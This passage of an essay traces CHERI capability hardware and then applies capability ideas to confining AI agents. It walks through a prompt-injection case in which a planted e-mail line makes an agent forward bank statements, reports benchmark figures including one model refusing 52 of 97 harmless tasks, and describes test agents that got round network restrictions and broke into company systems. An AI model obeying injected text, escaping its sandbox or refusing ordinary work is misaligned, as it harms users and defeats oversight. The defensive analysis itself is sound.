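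The test machine had one processor core, so the program had to wait during each search. With a second core doing the searching, Cornucopia's average slowdown on the SPEC programs fell to 8 percent, and the worst case to 90 percent. All these figures are relative to a CHERI processor that does nothing about freed memory, so they exclude the slowdown from CHERI itself.

PICASSO also stopped all 1,385 faulty programs in a standard set of tests for misuse of freed memory, with no false alarms. Gülmez and colleagues argue that CHERI's designers went too far in rejecting tables altogether. CAL-TSS compared unique names on each use of a capability, and their table restores a small part of that check using only one bit per object.

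Small devices can use a simpler method. CHERIoT, a 32-bit version of CHERI that Microsoft developed for microcontrollers, keeps one bit for every 8 bytes of memory that programs can allocate. Whenever a program loads a capability from memory, the processor checks the bit for the object the capability points to and clears the capability's tag if the program has freed that object. The bits take up 4 kilobytes for 256 kilobytes of allocatable memory. They would take up 256 megabytes for 16 gigabytes, so Gülmez and colleagues consider the method unsuitable for larger computers.

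### Memory safety and least authority

CHERI's main selling point is memory safety, but the project also has an older aim of dividing a program into parts that can't harm each other. Recompiling a program provides much of the memory safety but very little of this separation.

Suppose a photo viewer uses a third-party library to decode images. If a malformed photo makes the library write past the end of a buffer, CHERI blocks the write. But hostile code hidden in the library can still open the user's e-mail through a system call. The call breaks no memory rule, and the kernel allows it because it comes from the user's process, whose ambient authority the library shares.

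To prevent this, the developer has to put the library in a compartment, which is a protection domain inside the process. CHERI supports this with sealed capabilities, which a program can hold and pass on but cannot use or change until something unseals them. A call works as follows:

1. The viewer holds two sealed capabilities, one for the library's code and one for its private data, both with the same object type.
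2. It puts a read-only capability for the compressed photo and a writable one for the finished picture in registers.
3. It executes `CInvoke`. The processor checks that the two types match, unseals both capabilities and jumps to the library's code in one step.
4. The library decodes the photo and returns through another sealed pair.

This is a protected procedure call. As on System 250, software must first clear the registers of any capabilities that the library should not receive. The system must also stop the library from making its own requests to the kernel, for example with restrictions like Capsicum's.

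The CHERI Research Centre at Cambridge runs its own website on a version of the NGINX web server divided into compartments. Outside developers have found it much harder to compartmentalise software. Faily reports that they could not find adequate instructions, and that even at a meeting of the CHERI community, people seemed to lack a shared definition of compartmentalisation. When one team's program crashed inside a compartment, the debugger could not identify the line of source code responsible.

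CHERIoT makes more use of capabilities for purposes other than memory safety. To allocate memory, a program must present a capability tied to a quota, and only the same capability can free that memory. KeyKOS rationed storage with space banks in a similar way.

Memory safety and compartments do not close covert channels. ElAtali, Gülmez and colleagues (2025) point out in *BLACKOUT* that CHERI alone does not stop one program from inferring another's secrets from the timing of its operations.

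### Fifteen teams port their software

The best independent evidence about adoption comes from Faily's study for Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. Fifteen teams from companies and universities spent up to 12 months moving software to Morello, a prototype computer that the processor designer Arm built to test CHERI. The teams chose software with military uses, such as drone flight controls and a vehicle monitoring system. Faily analysed their written reports for common themes.

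The team that ported one library of 216,650 lines added ten lines to set up the compiler and changed another 39, or about one line in 4,400 altogether. Teams also found that CHERI's tools detected memory errors that were otherwise hard to find. One team suggested testing software on Morello even if customers would run it on ordinary processors.

But a count of changed lines leaves out the time that developers spend finding them, as Faily notes. It also leaves out everything around the code. He groups the obstacles into six types:

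| Obstacle | Example |
|---|---|
| Dependencies | One team needed a Python package that relied on two others, and nobody had ported those to CheriBSD |
| Scarce knowledge | Instructions were out of date, or scattered over several organisations' websites |
| Missing tools | Teams lacked their usual editors and code analysers |
| Old assumptions in code | A build tool used the size of a pointer to decide whether a computer was 32-bit or 64-bit, and did not expect 128 |
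| Performance | A widely used communication library sometimes lost 35 percent of its throughput |
| Instability | Some drivers crashed the whole operating system |

Several of these would affect any new platform, and Morello was only a prototype. The teams had funding and technical support, so a company working alone might find the move harder. But most of the teams were new to CHERI, and most still got at least part of their software running.

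The study provides less evidence about security, because the teams mostly tested whether their software still worked and rarely tried to attack it. Faily lists ways a careless conversion could create new weaknesses, such as by accepting compiler settings that favour compatibility over protection.

### Nine programmers and a missing tag

Alhindi and Hallett studied how hard it is to change individual lines. They gave nine C programmers who had never ported code to CHERI an hour to make an 89-line program work. The participants had read two introductory documents and could explain what a capability was. The task required changing the types of only five variables.

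The compiler gave two warnings. All nine participants dealt with the first, about adding two values that could both be capabilities. The second was about code that stored a pointer to a file in a `long` variable. A `long` has room for the address but not for the bounds, permissions or tag, so the program crashed when it tried to use the pointer. Six participants solved this, and three gave up.

The second error was hard partly because the program passed the value through several functions. Changing the type in only the first function made the warning disappear, but the program still crashed. Five participants had been confident that the program would run despite the warnings, just without CHERI's protection. Many began to change types at random, which Alhindi and Hallett call "floundering". They blame the documentation and the way the compiler presents these problems, and suggest making some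 of them errors instead of warnings.

The study covered only nine people and one small program, so it can't show how often professional developers would struggle, but it helps explain how a project that changes only 49 lines can still take months.

### How much CHERI slows programs down

Capabilities are twice as large as ordinary pointers, so programs that use many of them need more memory and fit less data in the processor's caches. The hardware can check capabilities at the same time as it does other work.

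ElAtali and colleagues found that a research processor ran 23.5 percent slower with CHERI and their own extension, which protects secret data from timing attacks, than without either. The extension accounted for only 1.5 percent, leaving roughly 22 percent for CHERI. Their benchmarks were small, and many were chosen to test the handling of secret data, so large programs could give a different result.

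Faily could not determine whether the 35 percent loss on Morello came from CHERI, the prototype's design or porting mistakes. Both figures are far below the factor of two or three that Colwell attributed to the 432's object model, but they are large enough for a manufacturer of phones or servers to notice, and a commercial design would have to do better.

### Public money and a smaller market

The British government has paid for much of the effort to turn CHERI into a product. Its Digital Security by Design programme began in 2019 with £70 million of public money, some of which went to Morello. The *Final Impact Evaluation Report* (2025) from UKRI, the research agency that funded the programme, counts another £238 million from private organisations, including Google and Microsoft.

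The original plan was for Arm to include CHERI in one of its standard processor designs, from which it could spread to phones. The evaluation concluded that this was "not likely in the medium term". According to the evaluation, the technology worked, but updating all the software around a phone would take a prohibitive amount of work unless a major supplier demanded it. When the evaluation was completed in July 2025, no product based on the programme was in use.

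The programme therefore turned to microcontrollers, the small processors inside devices such as sensors and industrial equipment. As with Plessey's telephone exchanges and the products that use seL4, the manufacturer usually chooses all the software, and there is less of it to convert. These are the main commercial efforts:

- **Codasip**, which sells processor designs to chip makers, demonstrated the first commercial CHERI processor, the X730, in 2023, after a customer had prompted the work. It has since added CHERI to another design and is helping to bring Linux to CHERI.
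- **SCI Semiconductor** is developing a family of CHERIoT chips called ICENI. In November 2025 CHERIoT (2025) announced version 1.0 of its specification, and said that the first chips were on their way back from the factory and that mass production would follow in 2026. The company raised £5 million in September 2026 to expand production, according to Today's Startup News' *SCI Semiconductor Raises £5M* (2026). In November, Hackett (2026), in *SCI Semiconductor*, still described it as developing the chips.

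CHERI also needs standards, so that the same software can run on chips from different companies. RISC-V International has been working on one, under the provisional name "Y". In May 2026, LLVM's *[RISC-V][MC] Introduce initial support for RVY (CHERI)* (2026) added the first instructions from draft 0.9.8.2 of the standard to the main version of LLVM, a widely used set of compiler tools. The CHERI Research Centre still listed the standard as work in progress in mid-2026. The CHERIoT project plans to follow the standard in version 2.0 of its design.

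The CHERI Alliance, an industry group, has promoted CHERI since November 2024. Its governing board includes people from Google, the telephone company BT and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, according to slides from the CHERI Alliance (2026).

In November 2025 the government announced up to £21 million more in public funding, according to UKRI's *£21 million backing for technology to stop cyberattackers*. Some of the projects it is funding run until March 2028. But in the slides *DSIT at CHERI Blossoms 2026*, Finn (2026), the official in charge of cyber innovation policy, was still asking CHERI's supporters for evidence-based stories of adoption.

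Faily explains why such stories are scarce. Software companies want to know whether moving to CHERI will pay off, and chip makers want to know whether anyone will buy the chips. Neither group can easily get its evidence until the other has acted. Governments can pay for the first chips and the first software conversions, but they can't supply the customers who would keep the business going.

### Rust and memory tagging

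CHERI also has competitors that require fewer changes to hardware or existing programs. Rust is a programming language whose compiler rejects most memory errors before a program runs, so it works on any processor. Schreyer cites figures from Android, where memory-safety errors fell from 76 to 24 percent of vulnerabilities over six years as developers adopted memory-safe languages. Phones were the market that CHERI's designers had originally hoped to reach.

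Rust is less useful for existing code. ElAtali and colleagues call a complete rewrite of the world's C and C++ "economically impossible". Rust programs often call C libraries, and programmers can mark parts of their code as "unsafe" to escape some of the compiler's checks. CHERI could protect both the libraries and the unsafe code, so a developer might reasonably use Rust and CHERI together.

Memory tagging requires new hardware but leaves pointers at their normal size. In Arm's version, each 16-byte block of memory has a 4-bit number, and each pointer has a matching number in unused bits of its address. In the earlier example, the allocator might give the name buffer the number 5 and the next block 9. When the program tries to write the 17th character, the pointer's 5 does not match the block's 9, and the processor reports an error. When the program frees the buffer, the allocator can change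 its number, so most uses of the old pointer fail too.

With only 16 possible numbers, an old pointer's number will match the randomly chosen number of the memory it leads to about once in 16 times, and the error will go undetected. Tagging also can't detect an overflow that stays within a 16-byte block. CHERI's bounds don't depend on chance, and an attacker who learns what a capability contains still can't forge one.

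Memory tagging has nevertheless reached customers sooner than CHERI. Google's Pixel 8 phone offered it in 2023, and in September 2025 Apple introduced its own improved version with the iPhone 17, switched on by default for the kernel and many system processes. With tagging, an operating system can protect much of an existing program's memory without the developer recompiling the program.

Intel proposes combining tagging with shadow stacks, which are protected copies of the addresses that functions return to. It tested shadow stacks against an attack on FreeBSD's kernel that exploited a bug found by Mythos, an AI system from Anthropic. Shadow stacks stopped the attack, which had succeeded without them. However, Intel was testing its own product against a single attack, and shadow stacks do not prevent the memory error itself. Intel also notes that Mythos has found mainly memory-safety bugs,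 much faster than people could. If such tools make these bugs easier to find and exploit, buyers will have more reason to pay for protection, whether from CHERI or one of its rivals.

### The old obstacles

CHERI's designers addressed the problem of existing software. Unlike the Unix programs that ran on KeyNIX, a C program gains real protection on CHERI after recompilation and usually a few changes, so both the developer and the buyer benefit early. The remaining difficulty is that many programs have to move to CHERI together. A phone maker would need to rebuild and test its operating system, its libraries and eventually its customers' apps, whereas turning on memory tagging would take much less work.

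Demand for CHERI is stronger than it was for the older machines, because memory errors now cause damage that companies and governments can measure. But the demand is for memory safety, which a manufacturer could provide by recompiling everything for CHERI without creating any compartments. Every program would still be able to open all of its user's files. Dividing programs into compartments takes the same kind of work that made Capsicum hard to use, and someone still has to decide what each part needs, as Cook found on CAP.

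CHERI largely avoids the old objection that nobody can tell who has access. Most of its capabilities refer to memory and disappear when the program ends, and CheriBSD still uses ordinary Unix permissions to decide who can open a file. This is close to the short-term use of capabilities that Lampson accepted.

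## Confining AI agents: the same choice again, 2023 to 2026

CHERI can protect a program from its own memory errors, but an AI agent can do harm even when its code works correctly. In an agent, a language model (an AI system that reads and writes text) chooses actions such as opening a file or sending an e-mail, and ordinary programs called tools carry them out. The agent usually has its user's files, logins and network access, which is ambient authority. Rules may limit which tools the agent can use, but *AgentCap* (2026), which proposes a capability system for agents, notes that these rules commonly grant access for a whole session, not for a single task.

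A model receives instructions and data as one stream of text, so a sentence in a web page or an e-mail can work as a command. The programmer Simon Willison named this attack prompt injection. Developers train models to ignore such commands. In *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), however, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues conjecture that persistent attackers will always get past such defences. They argue that designers should treat the model as untrusted and enforce limits outside it, as an operating system does with any program.

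### An e-mail agent as a confused deputy

Suppose Ann tells her agent, "Find Ben's address in my last e-mail and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting." That e-mail came from an attacker, who gave a false address for Ben and added an instruction for AI assistants to forward Ann's bank statements.

1. The agent reads the e-mail, using Ann's login.
2. The model treats the attacker's line as an instruction and asks the mail tool to forward the statements.
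3. The mail server checks whether the request comes from Ann's account. It does, so the server sends them.
4. The agent sends the reminder to the false address.

Like Tymshare's compiler, the agent uses one person's authority to carry out another's wishes, even though every access check works correctly. The compiler took only a file name from its customer, but anyone whose text the agent reads can give it a new task.

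Least authority would stop only part of this attack. An agent with only the capabilities to read one e-mail and send one message could not reach the bank statements. But it would still have to send the reminder to an address it found in the e-mail, which could be the attacker's.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

In April 2023 Willison proposed dividing an agent between two models. One takes the user's request and can use tools. The other reads untrusted text and has no tools. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) developed this idea into CaMeL, a system they describe in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a request much like Ann's:

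1. The planning model sees Ann's request and a description of the tools, but not her e-mail. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the last e-mail, has the second model find Ben's address in it, and sends a reminder to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the e-mail and attaches labels that record where the text came from and who may read it.
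3. The second model reads the e-mail and returns an address. The interpreter gives the address the same labels as the e-mail.
4. Before calling the mail tool, the interpreter checks a policy that allows messages only to trusted recipients. The address came from an untrusted e-mail and is not one that Ann already trusts, so the interpreter asks her to approve it.

The line about bank statements has no effect because the program has no step that sends them, and the model that read the line cannot add one. Willison's original design would also have prevented the statements from being sent, but it would not have caught the false address, a weakness he learned of from the CaMeL paper.

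The CaMeL paper calls the labels capabilities, but in Hydra and KeyKOS a capability gives its holder access to an object. CaMeL's labels describe pieces of data, which makes them more like the secrecy labels of the Orange Book.

Someone also has to write CaMeL's policies and keep them up to date. Its designers list this as a limitation, along with the risk that users who are asked for approval too often will approve everything. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, writes that asking users to think about security policies makes him "deeply nervous".

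### How many tasks a confined agent completes

Researchers often test such systems on *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which gives agents 97 tasks, such as counting the day's appointments, and plants instructions in the data to divert them. In the June 2025 version of the CaMeL paper, CaMeL completed 77 percent of the tasks, compared with 84 percent for an unprotected agent.

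A later test was much less favourable to CaMeL. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks, although none of 629 attacks succeeded. The SecureClaw system, which lets the model keep choosing actions as results come in, completed 59, but a small share of attacks on it succeeded. The gap may overstate CaMeL's disadvantage, because the researchers were comparing it with their own system and had to adapt its code to the test.

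The choice of model also matters a lot. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) adapted AgentDojo for teams in which one agent delegates work to others. They set no policies, so the losses come from fixing the plan in advance, not from refused actions. The last two columns show how often attacks succeeded.

| Model | Tasks completed without CaMeL | Tasks completed with CaMeL | Attacks without CaMeL | Attacks with CaMeL |
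|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 87% | 73% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69% | 54% | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78% | 38% | 36% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76% | 42% | 25% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 28% | 13% | 2% | 0% |

Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 tasks even when they contained no attack, perhaps because the test resembled one. On the other 45, it completed 91 percent without CaMeL and 84 percent with it.

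Most of the failures occurred because the planning model had to write the whole program before seeing any data. An ordinary agent that learns from an e-mail that a meeting has moved can look up the new place, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its plan allowed for the change.

With GPT-5.5, CaMeL lost 13.4 percentage points and prevented no attacks, because none succeeded even without it. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that this model is safe, since AgentDojo's attacks are fixed and participants in a large public competition found attacks that worked on every leading model tested. But a buyer who looked only at these figures would have little reason to choose the version with CaMeL.

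### Teams of agents, and agents that use a screen

A team of agents can be open to attack even when each agent is protected separately. Suppose one agent looks up job applicants in a database, and a second puts the results into a written request to a third. The third agent treats the whole request as its user's instructions, so a command hidden in the database can change that agent's plan. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, any such team has this weakness if one of its tools returns untrusted data.

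The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for instructions and data, and its interpreter keeps anything that came from a tool out of the instructions. System 250 separated data from capabilities for a similar reason. No attack in the test succeeded against multi-CaMeL, but GPT-5.5 completed only 66 percent of the tasks, and GPT-4.1 only 25 percent. The protection also depends on the interpreter's labels, and the interpreter sometimes labels a result as trusted even when untrusted data decided which branch of the program ran.

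Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder still to confine. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write a program without seeing the screen. The program had to allow for cookie notices, failed clicks and browsers that might already be open, so the average plan had about 40 branches, compared with about 4 on AgentDojo. Leading models kept at most 57 percent of their performance under this system, although some smaller models did better with it than without it.

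An attacker could also exploit the plan's branches. If the plan includes a step for closing cookie notices, a fake notice inside an advertisement can lead the agent to the attacker's website, even though the agent follows its plan exactly.

Other designs are closer to the older capability systems. In AgentCap, an agent must present an unforgeable capability for each action, and a separate gateway checks it before passing the request to the tool. The capability works only within its session and only for the chain of agents that received it. The designers of these systems know the earlier capability research. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), which proposes capabilities for coding agents, cites Miller and Shapiro, and *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) cites Levy's survey.

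### What shipping agents use

Commercial agents mostly rely on sandboxes and requests for approval. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) reports that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs each task by default in a container that the operating system isolates from the user's files and the network. Anthropic's Claude Code starts with read-only permission and asks the user before writing anything. According to Christodorescu and colleagues, it can also use a model to assess proposed actions, and it has an optional sandbox.

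This is much the same combination that phones use, and it has the same weaknesses. The rules about when to ask can also be wrong. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a case in which Claude Code asked for approval before running most commands that could send data out, but mistakenly allowed one without asking. An attacker could have used that command to extract passwords.

### What OpenAI changed after the incidents of 2026

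In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got around their network restrictions and broke into systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No outside attacker directed them. Christodorescu and colleagues trace the failure partly to a shared service meant only to fetch software packages. The service had wider network access than the agents and also made other requests on their behalf, so it too was a confused deputy.

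In August OpenAI announced changes to its research systems. SecurityWeek reports that any job running untrusted code, including model-written code, must now use a stronger sandbox. OpenAI also changed its network boundaries so that an intruder who takes over one job does not automatically gain access to the internet or the internal network. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) adds that the company removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced "standing privileges", meaning access that a job has even when it doesn't need it. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), training of its most advanced models ran with no live internet access.

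Reducing standing privileges is a move toward least authority. The sandboxes and network boundaries are coarser, because they limit a whole job at once. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* describes software that inspects a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and refers suspicious cases to automated investigators. Monitoring can catch an agent misusing access that its sandbox allows.

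These changes kept many of OpenAI's jobs paused until the company could move them to the new systems. But OpenAI controls all the software in its own laboratory, as Plessey did in its telephone exchanges, so it could impose the changes without persuading anyone else. Its customers' agents, however, have to work with whatever software the customers already have.

### Reasons to expect the old outcome

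The first risk of confining an agent is that it becomes less useful. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, discusses designs that deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks. Companies sell general-purpose agents on their ability to attempt almost anything, so these designs remove part of what customers pay for. Customers notice the failed tasks at once but not the attacks that were prevented, a point Lampson made about secure systems in general.

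Agents also depend on existing software. A mail server or a command shell checks which user is making a request, so an agent that logs in as Ann can do whatever Ann can, just as a Unix program under KeyNIX could do whatever its user could. An agent that operates software through a screen is even harder to confine, because a click might close a notice or delete a file, depending on where it lands. Foerster and colleagues conclude that this makes policies difficult to apply.

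Competition favours giving agents more access. Anthropic's engineers write in *How we contain Claude across products* that a year earlier they would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service. Such access has since become routine, and they say it makes developers more productive. A company that withheld it while its rivals did not would lose some of that productivity. The engineers believe that training and safeguards have made failures less likely, but acknowledge that a single failure could do increasing damage.

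In *Gaming the Future*, Duettmann, Christine Peterson and Mark Miller (2024) connect the history of capabilities directly to AI. Miller also co-wrote *Capability Myths Demolished* and *Paradigm Regained*. The three blame much of today's insecurity on access control lists and recommend capability systems such as seL4 as a foundation. They argue that attacks have been limited so far because finding flaws and writing malicious software took skilled people's time. AI removes that limit, so they want secure systems in place before more powerful AI arrives.

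They do not expect buyers to demand this. A small company can follow the usual practices because attackers prefer larger targets, and by the time it is large, it can afford to manage its security problems without fixing them. They also predict that after a major breach, most organisations would put more effort into the methods they already use. OpenAI's response in 2026 partly fits that prediction. The company strengthened its sandboxes and monitoring, but it also reduced the access its jobs had by default.

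### Reasons to expect a different one

Duettmann, Miller and Peterson think that secure systems could spread by growing inside insecure ones. Personal computers first worked alongside mainframes and only later replaced most of them. A capability system could likewise run old programs in sandboxes while developers wrote new ones for it. They also point to cryptocurrencies, where anyone who finds a flaw can steal money at once, so insecure projects fail early. AI agents may face similar pressure, because an attacker can plant malicious instructions in a web page and reach every agent that reads it.

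Agents are still a young platform. Developers are now writing many of the tools that agents use, and could make each tool accept a narrow permission before much software relies on broad ones. A few companies supply most of the leading models, which gives them some of the power that Apple and Google used to impose sandboxes on phone apps. Their power is limited because anyone can run a model with downloadable weights under whatever rules they choose.

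The harm is also easier to see than it was in the 1980s. When an agent breaks into another company's systems, the victim never agreed to a software licence and may be able to sue. Legal liability could make confinement worth paying for even if users never ask for it.

AI may also make old programs easier to change. Coding agents can now help with the kind of searching and fixing that slowed teams porting software to CHERI. An agent could replace file names with capabilities throughout a program's code, which would reduce the biggest obstacle KeyKOS and EROS faced.

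Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, take this argument furthest. They want powerful computers to run only programs that come with a mathematical proof that the program meets a stated requirement. The operating system kernel seL4 already has such proofs, but they say it took "gargantuan effort". They expect AI to write both programs and proofs much faster. A small, trusted checker would verify each proof, so nobody would have to trust the AI that wrote it. They acknowledged in 2023 that AI could not yet verify programs well enough, but AI has since proved several famous open conjectures, so finding proofs looks like less of an obstacle now.

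Under the proposal, governments would require every supplier of sufficiently powerful hardware to refuse programs without proofs, much as regulators require evidence before a company can sell a drug. Adoption would therefore not depend on demand from buyers. The Orange Book is a discouraging precedent, because most manufacturers aimed for its lower ratings. But it applied mainly to what the government bought, whereas this rule would apply to the whole market.

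The harder problem is deciding what to prove. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest starting with simple requirements, such as blocking anyone without valid credentials from entering a computer. Ann's agent would have met that requirement, because it used her login to send the bank statements. A proof also covers only a model of the hardware, so it would not rule out physical faults like those Schreyer tested on CHERI.

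### Where the comparison breaks down

An agent restricted to the access it needs can still misuse that access. Sometimes a narrower permission is enough to prevent this. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) describes a gym's booking agent whose permissions specified which service it could call, but not whose reservations it could change. A separate capability for each reservation would fix that, as in Levy's shared-calendar service.

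But suppose Ann asks an agent to repair her company's payroll program. The agent must have a capability to change the program, and the same capability would let it raise someone's salary. Ann needs another way to catch an improper change, such as tests or a second person who reads the changes.

The older systems could not stop a program from misusing the access it needed either. A compiler with a capability for its output file could still write a faulty program there. But a compiler does one job, so its author could decide in advance what access it needed and test whether it worked. An agent's job changes with every request, and may change again as the agent learns more. Christodorescu and colleagues consider it an open problem to turn a request in ordinary language into a precise policy. A model could write the policy, but then the protection would depend on a model's judgment again.

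They also examined eleven real attacks on agents. They classify six as failures of least privilege, but all eleven as failures to control where information went. Controlling the flow of information is especially difficult with a language model because it mixes everything it reads. If an agent reads a confidential report and a hostile web page, a cautious system has to label whatever the agent writes next as both confidential and untrusted. After a few more documents, almost everything carries every label, and the system must either block ordinary work or make exceptions. CaMeL reduces the problem by keeping untrusted text away from the planning model, but as a result its agents cannot change their plans when they learn something new.
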